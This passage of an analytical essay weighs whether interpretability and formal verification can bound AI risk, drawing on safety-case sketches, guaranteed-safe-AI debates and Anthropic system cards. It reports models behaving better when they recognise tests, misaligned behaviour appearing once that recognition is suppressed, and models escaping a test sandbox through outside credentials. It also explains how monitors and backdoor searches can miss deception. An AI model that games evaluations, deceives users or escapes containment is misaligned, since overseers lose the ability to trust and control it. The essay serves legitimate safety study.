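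The sketch includes a check for models that behave well only because they recognise a test. The developer tells the model either that it is being tested or that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring, and strengthens features related to truth so that the model acts as if the statement were true. The model passes if it is no more capable and no less well behaved when told that nobody is monitoring. Grosse worries that such steering could produce activations so unusual that the model notices them or behaves differently from normal.

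All the results in the sketch are hypothetical, and Grosse assumes the experiments go well. Even so, he concludes that none of his three sketches fully deals with sabotage. This one seems to fall short mainly because its central claim, that no harmful reasoning can bypass the chosen features, is a claim of completeness supported only by examples.

### Guarantees about the world outside the model

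Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or that a particular output does. The system itself can remain a black box. If a verifier checks every plan before anyone carries it out, people need to explain the part of the world that the plan affects, but not the network that produced the plan.

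Some researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, also wants to understand how networks work internally. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted a Python program that does the same thing, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Such a proof covers the program, so users benefit from it only if they run the program in place of the network. Making that replacement is easy for addition, but a program extracted from a language model would also have to contain the enormous number of facts the model stores.

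Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, criticises both ideas in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also thinks that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact don't help, because rounding causes real bugs. He objects that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people listed specific threats and asked why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

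Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee should account for the possibility that the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof based on it should hold over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic points out that engineers verified the software on the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. For example, engineers may be able to prove that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without being able to predict what it will be.

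The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and a colleague have proposed that such machines should have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans before making it. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of our genetic material does. Ammann answers that proving a virus can't infect people is much easier than predicting everything it would do. She suggests comparing each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If there were 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, this would take 30,000 comparisons. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

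This is a good answer to the claim that someone would have to simulate a whole human body. But it doesn't show that a sequence is "safe for humans", because the sequence could do harm in another way, such as by coding for a poison. The stricter definition of revealing a recovery code also rules out some harmless behaviour in order to get a property that people can check.

Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI doesn't suit chatbots, because language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety for them seems intractable. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems whose science is well understood. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a cautious but accurate model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Ammann's concession suggests that nobody can yet. For general-purpose assistants,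 then, guaranteed safe AI doesn't remove the need to know what happens inside the model.

### Showing that one mechanism is absent

The company might not need to understand the whole model to rule out one mechanism. Suppose we add a third input, f₃, to the one-neuron network, which is 1 if the text mentions a cat. It connects only to the neuron, with a weight of zero. Neither output can then depend on f₃, and anyone can confirm this by checking that weight, without knowing what the rest of the network does.

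The company can use the same idea by keeping the recovery codes away from the assistant and having an ordinary program compare them with what customers type. If the assistant never receives a code, it can reveal one only by guessing, with a one in 100 million chance per attempt. This guarantee holds for any model, even if nobody understands how the model works.

These arguments work because all the relevant information has to pass through one place, which someone can inspect or close. Large language models have few such places, since every layer can read what the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Models whose weights are mostly zero may have more. Deception also doesn't depend on one particular piece of information, like a recovery code, that a developer could withhold to make it impossible.

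Researchers can use ablations to test whether one feature contributes to a model's deception of users on certain texts. But if any component remains unexplained, the model could have another mechanism for deceiving them, and even a careful search of the weights could miss a cryptographically hidden backdoor.

Another of Grosse's sketches examines how training could have produced the mechanism, instead of searching the weights for it. In the one route it considers, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and later training for helpfulness makes the deceptive characters more common. To test for this, the developer gives a copy of the model a private scratchpad to reason in, adjusts the copy until it deceives between 10% and 90% of the time, and checks whether the later training would reward its deceptive answers more than its honest ones.

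The developer groups deceptive answers by type, checks that no type scores better than honest answers do on average, and confirms that deception becomes rarer as training continues. Comparing only the overall averages for honest and deceptive answers could miss a type of deception that training reinforces. Suppose honest answers score 4 on average, while 90% of deceptive answers score 2 and the other 10%, which use one particular trick, score 6. Deceptive answers average only 2.4, but training would still make the trick more common.

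If the experiment succeeds, the developer has evidence against one specific cause of deception without having explained the network, but the argument depends on several assumptions. The original model must not already be deceptive in the uses that matter. If training rewards hidden deceptive reasoning, it must also reward the same reasoning in the scratchpad. Any change that makes the model more deceptive in use must also show up during training. Grosse finds these assumptions plausible but not certain. Training that neither rewards nor punishes deception would also preserve whatever deception the model started with, perhaps in 1% of cases.

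Without a complete explanation, a developer can sometimes still show that a mechanism is absent, but only by relying on a bottleneck or on assumptions about training that a complete explanation would make unnecessary. For a narrow harm like leaking a code, closing the bottleneck is clearly the better choice.

### Interpretability in recent system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model and how risky they judge it to be. Anthropic has used interpretability in several of its assessments, mainly to find problems and to check whether tests can be trusted.

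Nanda and colleagues report that, in the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. If Anthropic had run 1,000 such tests without a failure, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate, about 27 times too low.

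This was a valuable result, and it didn't require much understanding. The researchers got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. But the steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and researchers who use this technique have to check that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the steering. The 8% is therefore evidence that a problem existed, but it doesn't put a bound on the problem's size.

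*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". They came from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used such features to investigate why the model behaved as it did. Grosse's sketch requires much more, including dictionaries for every layer and evidence that they miss no harmful reasoning.

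Anthropic's overall conclusions rest on many kinds of evidence. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Samuel Bowman discusses the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and describes nine representative pathways to catastrophe in 60 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses likelihoods in words. It calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, each rating such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

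Several moderate pieces of evidence add up to strong evidence only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose four checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 times. If they all fail in the same cases, because the model recognises that it is being tested, all four miss it one time in ten. The risk report lists as one of its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

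The August report also discusses why Anthropic had become less confident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at low.

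Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, followed in November. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, both new versions voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. To deal with that uncertainty, the company uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

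The risk rating is again low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, tentatively agrees. He also says that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data but doesn't specify what result would have changed the rating. An explanation that led to a numerical bound would answer his complaint, but none of these assessments offers one.

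### Is full understanding necessary?

Nanda and colleagues think interpretability can make AI much safer without coming close to full understanding. They say ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, has disappointed them. Autoencoder errors show no sign of going away, other parts of a network often compensate when researchers ablate one, and models now act over many turns with tools, which makes the algorithms to be explained far more complex. Partial understanding has already produced useful results, as with Sonnet 4.5. They don't want ambitious work to stop, but they call it one bet among several and would judge it by its results on practical tasks.

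In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. The summary of his interview with Wiblin suggests a more modest target of identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques.

A monitor that misses 10% of what it looks for would give much less protection if it always missed the same concepts than if its misses were random. Suppose a harmful plan uses one telltale concept on five occasions. If the monitor can detect that concept but misses it one time in ten, independently on each occasion, it misses all five only once in 100,000 times. But if the concept is among the 10% that the monitor can't detect at all, more occasions don't help. Because the concept could be one of these, the overall chance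 of missing the plan stays at about 10%. Other techniques can lower that chance if they detect concepts that the monitor can't.

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if people judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and complains that much of AI safety research no longer aims to solve the problem. Another replies that most progress comes from modest steps, which can still reduce the risk substantially.

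Nanda and colleagues recognise part of the danger. They describe a lie detector that only catches models whose reasoning includes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. They suggest continually asking how a task could differ from the real goal, which is sensible but works only for differences that somebody thinks of.

ARC holds that an algorithm could use an explanation no person could follow. Of these programmes, only ARC's aims to get a numerical failure rate for a large model from its internal structure, but ARC still lacks a method that works on trained networks.

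Tegmark thinks it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But such bounds don't require full understanding. Drug companies get theirs from trials, often without knowing exactly how the drug works. The comparison is weaker for AI systems that can recognise a trial and behave differently in it, which is the best argument for wanting evidence from inside the model.

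Full understanding seems necessary for one kind of promise, that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving people in any form. Nobody can make that promise about a large language model today, but developers don't need it for every decision. The company with the email assistant can withhold recovery codes from it, which guarantees that it won't leak them. If a customer asks whether the assistant might manipulate them, the company can describe its tests and what it has found inside the model, and give its best estimate of the risk.
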